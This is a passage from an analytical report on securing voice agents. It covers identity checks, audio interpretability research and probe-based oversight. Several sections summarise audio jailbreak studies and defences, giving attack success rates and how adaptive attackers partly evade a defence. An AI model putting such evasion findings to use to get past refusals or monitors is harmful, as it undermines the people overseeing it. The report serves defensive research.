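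Many of these sessions looked successful. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 65.4% of sessions, but only 52.5% without such a call, and ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0 completed 50.0%, but only 26.0% without one. The caller's identity should therefore come from a login or another check that the model cannot fill in itself. The tools in *Aegis* do this with a session token, which the software issues once a caller passes the identity check. The token proves that someone passed the check, but not that the same person is still talking.

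A second factor, such as a code from Ms Ortega's banking app, addresses the doubt about σ that remained after the agent's question, because it doesn't depend on the voice. A spoken PIN is weaker, since people nearby can hear it and a recording of the call may preserve it. A fraudster can also talk a customer into reading out a code. A second factor establishes only who is calling, so it doesn't help when a genuine customer wants more than the rules allow.

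Confirmation on another channel is a stronger check because the customer sees the action as well as proving who she is. If the bank's app shows the card and the new limit and waits for a tap, the check catches both impostors and misheard amounts. It fails if the impostor has her phone, or if she approves every message without reading it. Customers also can't use it when they are calling about a lost phone, which is one of the most common reasons for an urgent call to a bank.

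Reversible actions limit the damage when the other safeguards fail. The bank could delay the new limit by a day and notify Ms Ortega, so that she can cancel it. This works only if the customer or someone reviewing the action logs notices in time. Some actions also can't be fully undone. The bank can lower a limit again, but it may not recover money already spent, and it can't take back a balance that the agent has read to a stranger.

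### The cost to convenience

People use voice because it is quick and hands-free, and the available evidence suggests that each of these safeguards makes it less so. Latif and colleagues tested a separate decision layer, placed between the model and its tools, on recordings from smart glasses. Without the layer, Qwen2-Audio acted on 41.2% of remarks meant for other people. The layer reduced this to 7.9%, and the best text prompt reduced it to 19.4%.

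In exchange, such layers asked a question on about a quarter of genuine requests and interrupted more than a third of the conversations that had nothing to do with the agent. If one question in five fails to get a useful answer, the layer completes 79.0% of genuine requests, compared with 84.7% for the prompted model. These completion figures rest on assumptions about how people respond, and nobody measured how annoyed real users would be. One policy tuned purely for expected benefit never acted and asked a question 78% of the time.

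This is a good argument against confirming everything, but a much weaker one against confirming a few risky actions, because the burden depends on how common those actions are. In the simulation, the share of requests that led to a question fell from 62% to about 35% when risky actions fell from 40% to 10% of the total. Most customers rarely ask for a higher credit limit, and confirming the request in an app takes only a few seconds. Confirmation matters less for a kitchen timer, because if speech from a television sets one, the owner can just cancel it.

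The objection is strongest for people who can't easily use a screen, such as blind customers and drivers, because a mandatory tap could make the service unusable for them. A bank can call them back on their registered number or let them enter a PIN on the phone's keypad. It should test those routes as carefully as the app, because an attacker will choose whichever is easiest.

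## What researchers have found inside audio encoders

When a voice agent obeys a bystander, the audio encoder may have lost the difference between the user's voice and the bystander's, or that difference may have reached the language model but had no effect. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the first calls for a better encoder and the second for different training of the language model. To tell such cases apart, researchers examine the model's internal vectors. They train probes to test for properties chosen in advance, use sparse autoencoders to look for properties nobody has specified, and change the vectors to learn which ones affect the output.

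### What makes sound harder than text

Most of these methods come from research on text models. Text is easier to work with because it comes in ready-made units, so a researcher can look at which word part of a network was active on to help explain the activity. Whisper's encoder divides sound into positions of 20 milliseconds. At 150 words a minute, a word covers about 20 positions, and any one of them may contain only part of a vowel. As Faisal, Ta and colleagues note in *AR&D* (2026), a study of the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio, a single audio token may be too short to hold a complete or meaningful sound.

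The sequences are also long, with 1,500 vectors for half a minute of speech, compared with roughly 100 tokens for the same words in a text model. To keep the work manageable, many studies average the vectors over time, which can hide a sound that lasts only a tenth of a second.

Each position also reflects many properties at once, including the vowel, the speaker's pitch, accent and mood, room echo, and microphone quality. In real recordings, these properties tend to vary together. If all the Welsh speakers in a dataset used the same studio, a classifier that seems to detect a Welsh accent may be detecting the studio.

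Checking an interpretation takes time too, because somebody has to listen to the audio. The sparse autoencoders that Aparin and colleagues trained for Whisper-small in *AudioSAE* have 6,144 features per layer. Playing ten two-second clips for each feature would take about 34 hours per layer, or 410 hours for all 12 layers. Researchers therefore use captioning models for much of the labelling, but these models also make mistakes.

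### What a probe can show

A linear probe takes a vector h from a model whose weights stay fixed and computes

scores = Wh + b,

with one score for each possible label. Training adjusts only W and b, and the highest score decides the answer. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on each of the 32 encoder layers of Whisper-large-v3, after averaging the vectors over time. Speaker gender was easiest to extract at layer 25 (94.6% accuracy), noisy as opposed to clean speech at layer 27 (90.0%), and four accents of English at layer 22 (97.0%, where guessing would give 25%). Nobody trained Whisper to report any of these, yet all three remain available in the last third of its encoder.

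A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract information about the label from the vectors. It does not show that the model uses that information, or even that the label describes what the probe detected. For example, Glazer and colleagues took their clean and noisy speech from two parts of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Its creators divided the readers by how accurately an earlier speech recogniser transcribed them, so the probe may partly detect unfamiliar accents or unclear reading.

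Qwen2-Audio contains the same encoder, but when the researchers asked the model for the speaker's gender, it was right only 87.8% of the time. They conclude that the model "knows more than it explicitly shows". But the probe had been trained specifically for this task on 2,000 labelled recordings, and that training may explain some of the gap.

In Whisper's decoder, their probes separated speech from other sounds perfectly at layers 10 to 28, even though the researchers had focused on non-speech clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The decoder apparently contained information that could have prevented these mistakes while it was making them. However, the speech and the other sounds came from different collections, so the probes may have benefited from incidental differences between them.

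An untrained network preserves some information about its input, since loud speech produces different numbers from quiet speech whatever the weights are. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) therefore compared the encoders of four audio-language models with copies that had random weights. For Phi-4-multimodal, a probe distinguished spoken questions from statements with 79% accuracy, compared with 58% for the random copy, so training accounts for only 21 points of the accuracy.

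A probe can also fail because researchers applied it in the wrong place. In Phi-4, emotion in acted speech was about 84% decodable halfway through the encoder but was lost from the vectors that reach the language model. *Listening at the Right Layer* compares many kinds of audio encoder and finds that using only the final layer lowers scores by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of encoder and task, and by as much as 38. Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, tested six encoders on 13 datasets and argue that averaging a whole recording into one vector also makes probes a misleading measure of an encoder, because the average loses brief, scattered events.

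### From neurons to features

A probe can find only properties that someone has labelled. Researchers can also pick one neuron and listen to the recordings that activate it most. EllenaR (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, did this with Whisper-tiny, the smallest version, and believed it was the first such attempt on a model that combines audio and text. In one layer, 40 of the first 50 neurons seemed to match a recognisable sound, such as "m", "th" or white noise. But at least some of these neurons also responded, more weakly, to quite different sounds. Sadov later found the same mix in Whisper-tiny, with some neurons having one clear meaning and others having several.

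The usual explanation is that a network represents more properties than a layer has numbers, so each number has to serve several purposes. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo it by rewriting the vector h, which has d numbers, as a list z of m feature values, where m is several times d:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line is the encoding, in which σ sets most of the values to zero. The second is the reconstruction, which should come out close to the original h. In the classic version, training minimises

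L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the sizes of all the feature values and multiplies the total by λ, so every active feature increases the loss. Aparin and colleagues used a variant that drops the penalty and instead keeps only the largest feature values, on average 50 of the 6,144 at each position.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per position and an autoencoder had learned three features: hiss in the direction (1, 0), hum in the direction (0, 1) and click in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the biases are zero and encoding and decoding use the same directions, the vector (3, 4) gives initial values of 3 for hiss, 4 for hum and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for click. If the autoencoder keeps only the largest value, click = 5, it restores the vector exactly, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Using hiss = 3 and hum =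 4 would also restore it exactly, but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ.

Both versions therefore favour the click. That is right if the recording contained a click but wrong if it contained a hiss and a hum at the same time, and we cannot tell which from the vector alone. Text models have the same problem, but several things nearly always happen at once in a recording.

In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of HuBERT and found that a small group of the autoencoder's most variable features consistently coincided with phonetic events. Aparin and colleagues worked on a much larger scale in AudioSAE, training autoencoders for every encoder layer of Whisper and HuBERT, each on nearly 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

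### Giving a feature a meaning

An autoencoder produces numbered features, and researchers must work out what each one stands for. The basic method is to listen to the clips in which a feature is strongest. Aparin and colleagues also used several methods that need less listening.

If the recordings have labels, a program can test whether a single feature detects a labeled sound. Feature 6106 in layer 4 of HuBERT detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6. (F1 combines the share of flagged clips that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) Other single features tracked laughter, sighs and sneezes, but none reliably tracked breathing or animal sounds. Averaging the spectrograms around the moments when a feature is active can also show what the feature represents. Researchers used this method to find two features in layer 11 of HuBERT that mark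 the beginning and end of speech.

To label features with phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language, the researchers aligned recordings with their transcripts. A feature received a phoneme's label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. At least one active feature had the correct label in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is generous because dozens of features can be active in one frame.

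The automatic method joins the moments when a feature is active, has a captioning model describe them, and has GPT-4o mini summarise the captions. It suggested meanings that were missing from the datasets' labels, such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". But it described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mostly on music and environmental sounds, so the method is weakest on speech, the most important kind of audio for a voice agent.

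The choice of clips also affects the name. Faisal and colleagues, who worked inside the language model of Qwen2-Audio, rank clips for each feature by

r = μ × c,

where μ is the feature's average strength over the clip and c is the share of tokens at which it is active. Imagine a feature with a strength of 20 at one token out of 100 in one clip, and a strength of 0.1 at every token in another. The average favours the first clip (0.2 against 0.1), but r favours the second (0.1 against 0.002). Names based on r matched reference labels with an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.42 for average strength alone and 0.45 for coverage alone.

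Experts rated the accuracy of 50 of these feature names at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names given to raw neurons. The 50 names came from the 5,000 features with the most consistent clips, so the rating is weak evidence about the names of other features. The formula may also suit sustained sounds better than brief ones.

### Do the same features come back?

If the features reflect something real in the encoder, a second autoencoder trained from different random starting values should find them again. Aparin and colleagues count two features as the same if both are active in more than half of the frames where at least one is active. For example, two features that are each active in 100 frames match if they overlap in 70 frames (70/130 = 0.54) but not if they overlap in 60 (60/140 = 0.43). The table shows the proportion of 6,144 HuBERT features that had a match in the second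 autoencoder.

| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Environmental sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

The study's main claim, that over half of the features are stable across random seeds, holds for speech in layers 10 and 12 and for music in layer 10, but not for the earlier layers or for environmental sounds. The published seed comparison covers only HuBERT, so the claim is untested for Whisper. Some of the percentages may be too low because features that never became active on the test recordings could not match anything.

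Only 180 features, about 3%, matched between HuBERT and Whisper at layer 12, so almost all of the work of labelling one encoder's features will have to be redone for another.

### Removing features

A feature's name describes when it is active. To find out what depends on the feature, researchers can set it to zero and see what changes, a method called ablation. In 2023, EllenaR tried a cruder version, replacing the encoder's vectors for half a second of speech with those for padding. The words "answer hot questions" disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed the same. The effect was limited to those words because most of the encoder's attention goes to nearby positions. Whisper-tiny still produced a roughly accurate transcript when each position could attend only to the 1.5 seconds on either side.

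Individual properties are much harder to remove than words. Aparin and colleagues took recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet and removed features in order of how well each distinguished the letter A. After every removal, they retrained a classifier to see what it could still recover. With 1,152 features (19%) removed, the A was almost unrecognisable, while the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% of the features were gone. These results are better read as evidence that the A can be partly separated from the other vowels, although the abstract presents the two figures as the range needed to erase a concept.

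The 19% figure also depends on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier can fit its training data, removing 160 to 400 features was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the unregularised classifier as the stricter test, but acknowledge that it was numerically unstable because there were more features than training recordings.

One or two features were enough to recognise a vowel, but erasing it meant removing over a thousand because the information exists in many overlapping copies. Completely erasing traits such as accent meant removing around 2,000 features, whereas removing tens can be enough in text models. If a developer deletes the ten features most closely tied to accent, a classifier can probably still recover a caller's accent from the encoder.

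Glazer and colleagues used a related method, patching, to study why speech recognition sometimes substitutes a likelier word for the one spoken. Patching replaces part of a model's computation with the result from another recording, in this case white noise. In 700 synthetic sentences with phrases such as "white lice", Whisper made this kind of error 153 times and Qwen2-Audio 251 times. Researchers had mostly attributed these errors to the decoder, which works partly as a language model. Glazer and colleagues found that the bias already arises in the encoder and can override the sound, so replacing the decoder would not necessarily fix them.

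### Steering Whisper away from invented speech

Steering changes the vectors while the model runs. In the simplest version, researchers average the vectors from examples with the unwanted behaviour, subtract the result from the average for examples without it, and add a multiple of the difference v at the chosen layer:

h̃ = h + αv.

With a sparse autoencoder, they adjust selected features and then decode:

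h̃ = W_dec(z + αs) + b_dec,

where s is −1 for features to turn down, +1 for features to turn up and 0 for all others.

Aparin and colleagues used this to make Whisper less likely to detect speech in audio that contains none. They trained a classifier to predict these false detections and adjusted the 100 features that mattered most to the classifier. With α = 1, the average false detection rate across three datasets fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on clean English speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. With α = 3, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate reached 98.4%, which means the model had practically stopped transcribing.

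A false detection here means that Whisper's estimate of the chance of "no speech" was below 50%. The researchers did not count invented words. They report in an appendix that inserting the autoencoder without any steering lowered the false detection rate on one of the three datasets from 51% to 36%, so steering probably accounts for somewhat less than the full 70%.

In June 2026, Aparin, Popov and colleagues published *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, a follow-up with a stricter measure and nearly 27,000 test clips without speech. It also covers Whisper-large-v3 and Chinese speech. The table shows percentages before and after steering.

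| Model | Non-speech clips passed as speech | Word errors, clean English | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 72.63 → 14.11 | 3.50 → 4.45 | 21.96 → 79.01 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 86.88 → 27.33 | 2.11 → 3.70 | 9.29 → 59.92 |

The paper's abstract describes the harm to speech recognition as small. That is reasonable for Whisper-small in English, but the larger model made 75% more word errors, and both models became unusable in Chinese. The researchers suspect that the Chinese results were so poor partly because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech. Even without steering, passing Whisper-small's vectors through the autoencoder raised the Chinese character error rate to about 30%, on average across layers.

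Retraining did better than steering in this comparison. Calm-Whisper, a version of large-v3 with a few retrained parts in its decoder, cut false speech on a set of city noises from 96.0% to 15.5%, with a word error rate of 2.19% on clean English. Steering cut false speech on the same noises to 19.9%, with the higher English error rate shown in the table. Steering's main advantage is that it doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can switch it off.

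### The trouble with codecs

Aparin and colleagues also tried an autoencoder on EnCodec, a neural audio codec. Codecs compress sound into short codes and rebuild it from them, and many speech-generating models use them. The attempt failed because only about as many features were ever active as there are dimensions in EnCodec's vectors. An autoencoder like that does little more than express the same vectors in different coordinates, so the researchers left EnCodec out of their analysis.

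In September 2026, Wang, Feng and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to EnCodec and four other codecs in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed the number of active features in advance, which for EnCodec meant 13 out of 1,280 at a time. Since this sparsity doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful, they tested them by steering. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they selected the 30 features most characteristic of each group, changed those features' values, and had classifiers judge the rebuilt speech.

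Gender shifted most reliably. On Mimi, the codec in Kyutai's Moshi, changing randomly chosen features had much less effect than changing the selected ones, so the selected features seem to carry information about the speaker. EnCodec gave some of the weakest results, and no setting made its young voices sound older than they did without steering. One possible reason is that its vectors have only 128 numbers, the fewest of the five. Wang and colleagues suggest that representing sound in fewer dimensions may make its properties harder to separate.

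Steering generally made the speech harder to recognise and lowered its predicted quality, even on the better codecs. The features for age, gender and accent evidently also carry some information about the words. A codec that sounds good does not necessarily have clear internal features. Cosme-Clifford points out in *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (2026) that a model can produce plausible audio without directly representing pitch or timbre.

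### Predicting one layer from another

A sparse autoencoder describes a single layer. A transcoder has almost the same form, but it takes the vector at layer t and predicts the one at layer t + 1:

z = TopK(W_enc h⁽ᵗ⁾ + b_enc, K)

ĥ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = W_dec z + b_dec.

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. Researchers hope the few remaining features will explain how one layer produces the next. They usually score the prediction by R², the share of the next layer's variation that it accounts for. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), which applies transcoders to language models, also describes running the predicted vector through the model's remaining layers to see what the model outputs.

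In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues examined seven audio encoders using sparse autoencoders, transcoders, corrupted sound, steering and ablation. Their transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance, yet in the encoder they call Whisper-S, no route from layer to layer ran through features that stood for a single class of sound. Across all the layer transitions, the correlation between a transcoder's explained variance and how cleanly its features matched single classes was only 0.123, so differences in explained variance account for about 1.5% of the differences in interpretability.

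A likely reason is that each transformer layer adds its result to its own input, so the next vector resembles the current one. A transcoder can therefore score well by copying most of its input, without isolating anything a person would recognise. Good reconstruction without meaningful features also occurs outside audio. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

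Batra and colleagues also found that an encoder can look stable while its features are not. When they corrupted the sound, Whisper-S's overall vector barely changed direction, which would normally count as a sign of robustness. But the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped firing, which caused the largest drop in score in the study.

The example with the hiss, hum and click shows how this can happen. Suppose noise moves the vector from (3, 4) to (1.5, 4.6). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. But the initial values are now 1.5 for hiss, 4.6 for hum and 4.58 for click. Hum is now slightly higher than click, so the click feature falls from 5 to 0.

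Encoders differ in how many features carry the evidence for a label. In CLAP-HTSAT, which learned to match sounds with written descriptions, the average was about eight. The speech encoders used larger sets of features, each with several meanings. This makes interpretability work on voice agents harder, because they depend mainly on speech encoders.

### On the language model's side

Some researchers have studied how models process audio information after it leaves the encoder. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes running a model once on a recording and once on silence. Researchers then copy internal vectors from the first run into the second, a few at a time, to see which ones restore the original answer. The paper notes that interpretability work on speech and audio still relies heavily on observing vectors without changing them, which can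 establish only correlations.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) looks for circuits, which are small sets of components that can reproduce a model's behaviour when researchers replace the activity of all the other components. In two audio-language models, audio circuits generally reproduced less of the behaviour than text circuits of the same size. Audio processing therefore seems to involve more of the network, much as the speech encoders spread their evidence over more features.

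A logit lens applies a model's final step, which turns vectors into scores for words, to a vector from an intermediate layer. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) uses this on Qwen3-Omni and finds that answers to spoken questions can become readable in the middle layers, before the model has produced any output. For one clip that the model transcribed as gibberish, the lens showed "scandal", then "president" and finally "Nixon". Although the inputs were in English, 38% of the top-ranked words were Chinese, so a reviewer who searched only for English words would miss many of them. The paper presents its findings as qualitative, and they do not show how often such readings would be right.

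Peng and Nuchged ran the most direct test of whether a model fails to use information it already encodes. They gave four audio-language models recordings whose words stayed the same or nearly the same while the tone changed from statement to question or from one emotion to another. In eight of the 11 combinations of model and dataset, a logit lens could separate the categories in the language model's late layers. In seven of those eight, the model's answers reflected only part of the difference, or none of it.

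They measured this by comparing the model's success with the audio to its success with a transcript alone and with a transcript plus a written note about the tone:

recovery = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript).

If a model identifies 25% of angry speakers from the transcript, 85% with the note and 55% from the audio, its recovery is 50%, because the audio gives half the improvement that the note does. Audio Flamingo 3's recovery was 92% on one set of acted emotions but 43% on another. DeSTA2.5-Audio's recovery was 0% at telling questions from statements because it always answered "statement", even though its internal vectors separated the two perfectly.

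Peng and Nuchged changed the models' answers by editing those vectors. Adding a single direction at one layer raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni labelled correctly from 37% to 100%. Adjusting between 33 and 102 sparse features had a similar effect in 17 of 18 tests across the four models. This is good evidence that the vectors influence the answers, but it does not show that the models had learned to distinguish the tones, because a model that always answers "angry" would also label every angry clip correctly. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that edits strong enough to get every target clip right also made the models give the target label to some of the other clips.

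Phi-4's encoder, unlike the others, lost most of the difference in emotion before the language model received it. A better encoder might help Phi-4, while the other models mostly need training that makes them use the information they already receive. Peng and Nuchged tested tone of voice but not speaker identity, so the case of an agent obeying a bystander still needs a separate test.

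## Whether interpretability can serve oversight of voice agents

Someone overseeing a voice agent needs a warning when a sound misleads it, preferably before the agent acts. A tool that reads the model's internal vectors might provide that warning where a transcript cannot. Such tools are not as scarce for audio as researchers have often said.

### How scarce the tools are

*AudioLens* (2025), which examines how audio-language models represent sounds, cites many earlier analyses of speech encoders, some by layer and some by neuron. But earlier work on complete audio-language models dealt only with outward behaviour, such as bias and hallucination.

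That gap has narrowed. At least eight studies since June 2025 have examined the internals of complete audio-language models. They include *AudioLens* itself and *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026), which identifies and amplifies neurons that respond to acoustic information. At least ten papers from 2025 and 2026 apply sparse autoencoders to audio. Five cover encoders, three cover codecs or generators of music and sound, and two cover complete audio-language models. In February 2026, Faisal and colleagues called their work the first mechanistic interpretability framework for audio-language models, though other researchers had already edited Qwen2-Audio's activations in 2025.

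Developers have fewer ready-made tools than papers to choose from, and most of the software is research code for a single paper. The largest public feature set for speech encoders seems to be from Aparin and colleagues, with about 147,000 features across 24 layers of Whisper-small and HuBERT. Much more is available for text models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveys the use of sparse autoencoders on text alone, and cites uses including removing knowledge from a model, steering its reasoning and improving search. One reason audio lags is that language models can summarise what a text feature responds to, while audio models cannot yet describe sounds as reliably, according to *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek and colleagues, 2025).

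Full-duplex models have been studied the least. *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) connects two copies of Moshi and records their final-layer vectors as they talk to each other for 100 seconds. It studies the timing of turns, not safety. No public study seems to cover the internals of a closed full-duplex product such as GPT-Live.

### The argument for reading the vectors

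The case for using these tools in oversight has five premises:

1. Misleading audio produces different internal vectors from ordinary speech.
2. A tool can read the difference.
3. The reading still works in noise and with unfamiliar voices.
4. The overseer has access to the vectors.
5. The reading is fast enough for a conversation.

### Does misleading audio look different inside?

Interpretability can probably help oversee how voice agents handle harmful requests. In *AEGIS* (unrelated to Li and colleagues' *Aegis*, the test with simulated callers), Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate successful jailbreaks from harmless requests in six audio-language models. In Qwen2-Audio, the two became easier to separate in the middle and late layers, yet the probability of words that begin a refusal stayed near zero. The other five models showed a similar pattern. A probe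 could therefore catch requests that the model fails to refuse.

The jailbreaks and the harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes may have detected differences between recordings as well as intent. *SARSteer* offers a better-controlled comparison, pairing harmful and harmless requests that have similar wording and come from the same speech synthesiser. In Qwen2-Audio, the spoken pairs already separated in the early layers of the language model, while the written ones separated only in the middle layers. The paper suggests this is because audio has already passed through 32 encoder layers.

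Most of this evidence comes from the language model, not the encoder, whose vectors seem to group recordings more by sound than by intent. The television advert that orders washing powder is ordinary speech, so even with better tools, a probe might at best recognise that the voice came from a loudspeaker or a stranger.

### Can a tool read the difference?

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a classifier that reads one layer of LLaMA-Omni. To choose the layer, they compared the vectors for 636 recordings with those for their transcripts, using the score

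U = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs.

A high U means that a spoken sentence and its written version have similar vectors, while unrelated sentences do not. The score peaked at layer 21 of 32. The researchers then trained a small network on that layer's vectors, using safety examples converted from text to speech.

Its accuracy was between 82.0% and 98.9% on nine sets of spoken requests. This is surprising for LLaMA-Omni, because Peng and colleagues' map of its final layer showed harmful and harmless speech in a single cluster. The two may be easier to tell apart in the model's middle layers, or the final layer may separate them in a way the map did not show.

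However, most of the sets seem to contain only harmful requests, so high accuracy is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The lowest accuracy, 82.0%, came from a set that mixes toxic comments with harmless ones.

### Noise and unfamiliar voices

This is the least secure premise. In its favour, OmniGuard did about equally well on male and female versions of one benchmark (94.4% and 93.8%). But nearly all of its test speech was synthetic, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may fail if the underlying model doesn't understand the input. An accent that confuses the agent could therefore also cause the classifier overseeing it to fail.

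To test how well their defence, also called AEGIS, transfers to new attacks, Liao and colleagues left one of three benchmarks out of its training. Across the six models, the average share of unsafe answers was 2.6% on the omitted benchmark, compared with 0.4% when training included it and 17.9% with no defence. But on one omitted benchmark, Voxtral Small still gave unsafe answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% when training included it.

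Neither study tested real calls with background noise. Batra and colleagues found that useful sparse features in Whisper-S stop firing when the sound deteriorates, which gives reason to expect worse results on such calls. A developer would have to repeat the accuracy tests on recordings from the actual service.

### Access and speed

Verma et al. and Liao et al. both describe their methods as unsuitable for closed models. That is true for customers and outside auditors, but a closed model's developer can still read its vectors. OpenAI, for example, could run a probe on GPT-Live and give business customers only the score, but the customers would have to trust the probe without being able to examine it.

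An outsider could also run an open model on a copy of the audio and read that model's vectors. This may show that a recording is suspicious, but not how the closed agent interpreted it.

Speed is a smaller obstacle. OmniGuard reuses vectors the model already computes, and Verma and colleagues report that it is about 120 times faster than the fastest separate guard model. In their test on text, OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds and the guard model took 4.85. These are presumably totals for the benchmark's 520 prompts, so the saving would be less than a hundredth of a second per prompt. Llama Guard 3 took 87 seconds, or about 0.17 seconds per prompt on the same assumption, so the advantage over larger guards is more noticeable.

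Full-duplex conversation raises a different timing problem. OmniGuard averages the vectors over a whole request, and AEGIS reads the vector at the request's last token. A full-duplex agent may start to answer or call a tool before the request has a clear end, so a probe would have to keep updating its estimate as more speech arrived. The Moshi study shows that researchers can record vectors frame by frame, but nobody seems to have tested a safety probe that way.

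### Defences built on these ideas

OmniGuard only reads a model's vectors, but Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, changed them to defend against attacks. They ranked Qwen2-Audio's neurons by how much their activity changed when an adversarial perturbation was added to harmful requests, then replaced the activity of the most affected neurons with values from a clean recording. This raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to as much as 99%.

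This result is less impressive than it looks because the edits relied on a clean recording. Qwen2-Audio refused all the requests when the audio was clean, so copying enough activations from the clean version should restore the refusals. A deployed agent has no clean version and would have to approximate one by removing noise. The researchers tested this arrangement for usefulness but not safety. Replacing 5% of the language model's activations left answer quality about the same (6.80 out of 10, compared with 6.77) and raised the word error rate from 2.64% to 3.15%. Noise removal alone stopped 99.2% of attacks but lowered answer quality to 6.28. We therefore don't know how much protection the internal edits would add in use, and they triple the computation.

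*SARSteer* adds a direction associated with refusal to the model's vectors. It finds this direction by appending a written refusal, "I cannot assist with that", to harmful spoken requests and averaging the change in the vectors. To protect harmless requests, it removes the part of the direction that lies in the space where their vectors mostly vary:

v⊥ = v − UUᵀv,

where v is the original direction and the columns of U are the main directions of variation among harmless requests. Steering then uses v⊥ in place of v.

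On one set of harmful requests, this cut Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8%. The reductions were much smaller for Voxtral-Mini (34.0% to 30.0%) and Qwen3-Omni (7.2% to 5.2%), which had less room to improve. Both models still refused fewer than 2% of the matching harmless requests.

The paper argues that directions taken from speech itself are useless for steering. In one test, moving the vectors of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones raised Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate to 84.0%. A simpler explanation is that the edit made harmful requests look harmless to the model, so it answered them. But steering along a second speech-based direction, from answered requests towards refused ones, raised the rate to 90.8%. This is better evidence for the paper's argument, and it suggests that developers may not be able to control a model using a difference that a probe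 can detect.

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed pattern to the spectrogram before it reaches the encoder, rather than changing the model's internal vectors. Luo and colleagues class this as an external defence, but building it requires access to the model's internals, because the researchers calculate which frequency bands affect refusals strongly but speech recognition only weakly. Across four models and six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 41.6% to 14.6%. The method worked best against attacks that alter the sound and did little against persuasive wording, where the rate fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%. Answer quality dropped most for Qwen2.5-Omni, from 7.26 to 6.02 out of 10.

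AEGIS reads a vector in the middle of the model, estimates the risk g between 0 and 1, and adjusts later layers in proportion:

h ← h + α × g × B(A(h)),

where A and B are small trained matrices and α sets the overall strength. The reading does useful work here. When the researchers removed the risk estimate and adjusted every input, Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmless requests rose by 21.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points with it. Liao and colleagues call the loss of usefulness marginal, but for Gemma 4 E4B, refusals of harmless requests roughly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%.

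| Defence | What it reads or changes | Models tested with audio | Test against an attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | Reads one layer | LLaMA-Omni | None reported |
| SPIRIT | Replaces the activity of noise-sensitive neurons | Qwen2-Audio | None; the attacker knew only the model |
| SARSteer | Adds a refusal direction | Six, including Qwen3-Omni | None built around the defence |
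| ALMGuard | Adds a pattern to the spectrogram | Four, including Qwen2.5-Omni | Yes, on LLaMA-Omni |
| AEGIS | Reads a middle layer and adjusts later ones | Six, including Gemma 4 E4B | None |

ALMGuard cut the success rate of one attack on LLaMA-Omni from 78.1% to 2.9% when the attacker ignored the defence. The rate fell by only 11.9% when the attacker included the defence's pattern while preparing the sound, so about two in three attacks still succeeded.

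### Are checks from outside enough?

The rival view is that a developer should check the agent's inputs and outputs instead of its internal vectors. Such checks work with closed models, and a developer can keep them when the model changes. Guard models that take audio directly already exist, including *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) and a second, unrelated *OmniGuard* (2025).

Liao and colleagues compared several approaches on Qwen2-Audio. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on three benchmarks and the percentage-point change in refusals of harmless requests. AEGIS had not been trained on the benchmark being tested.

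| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| Transcribing with Whisper first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
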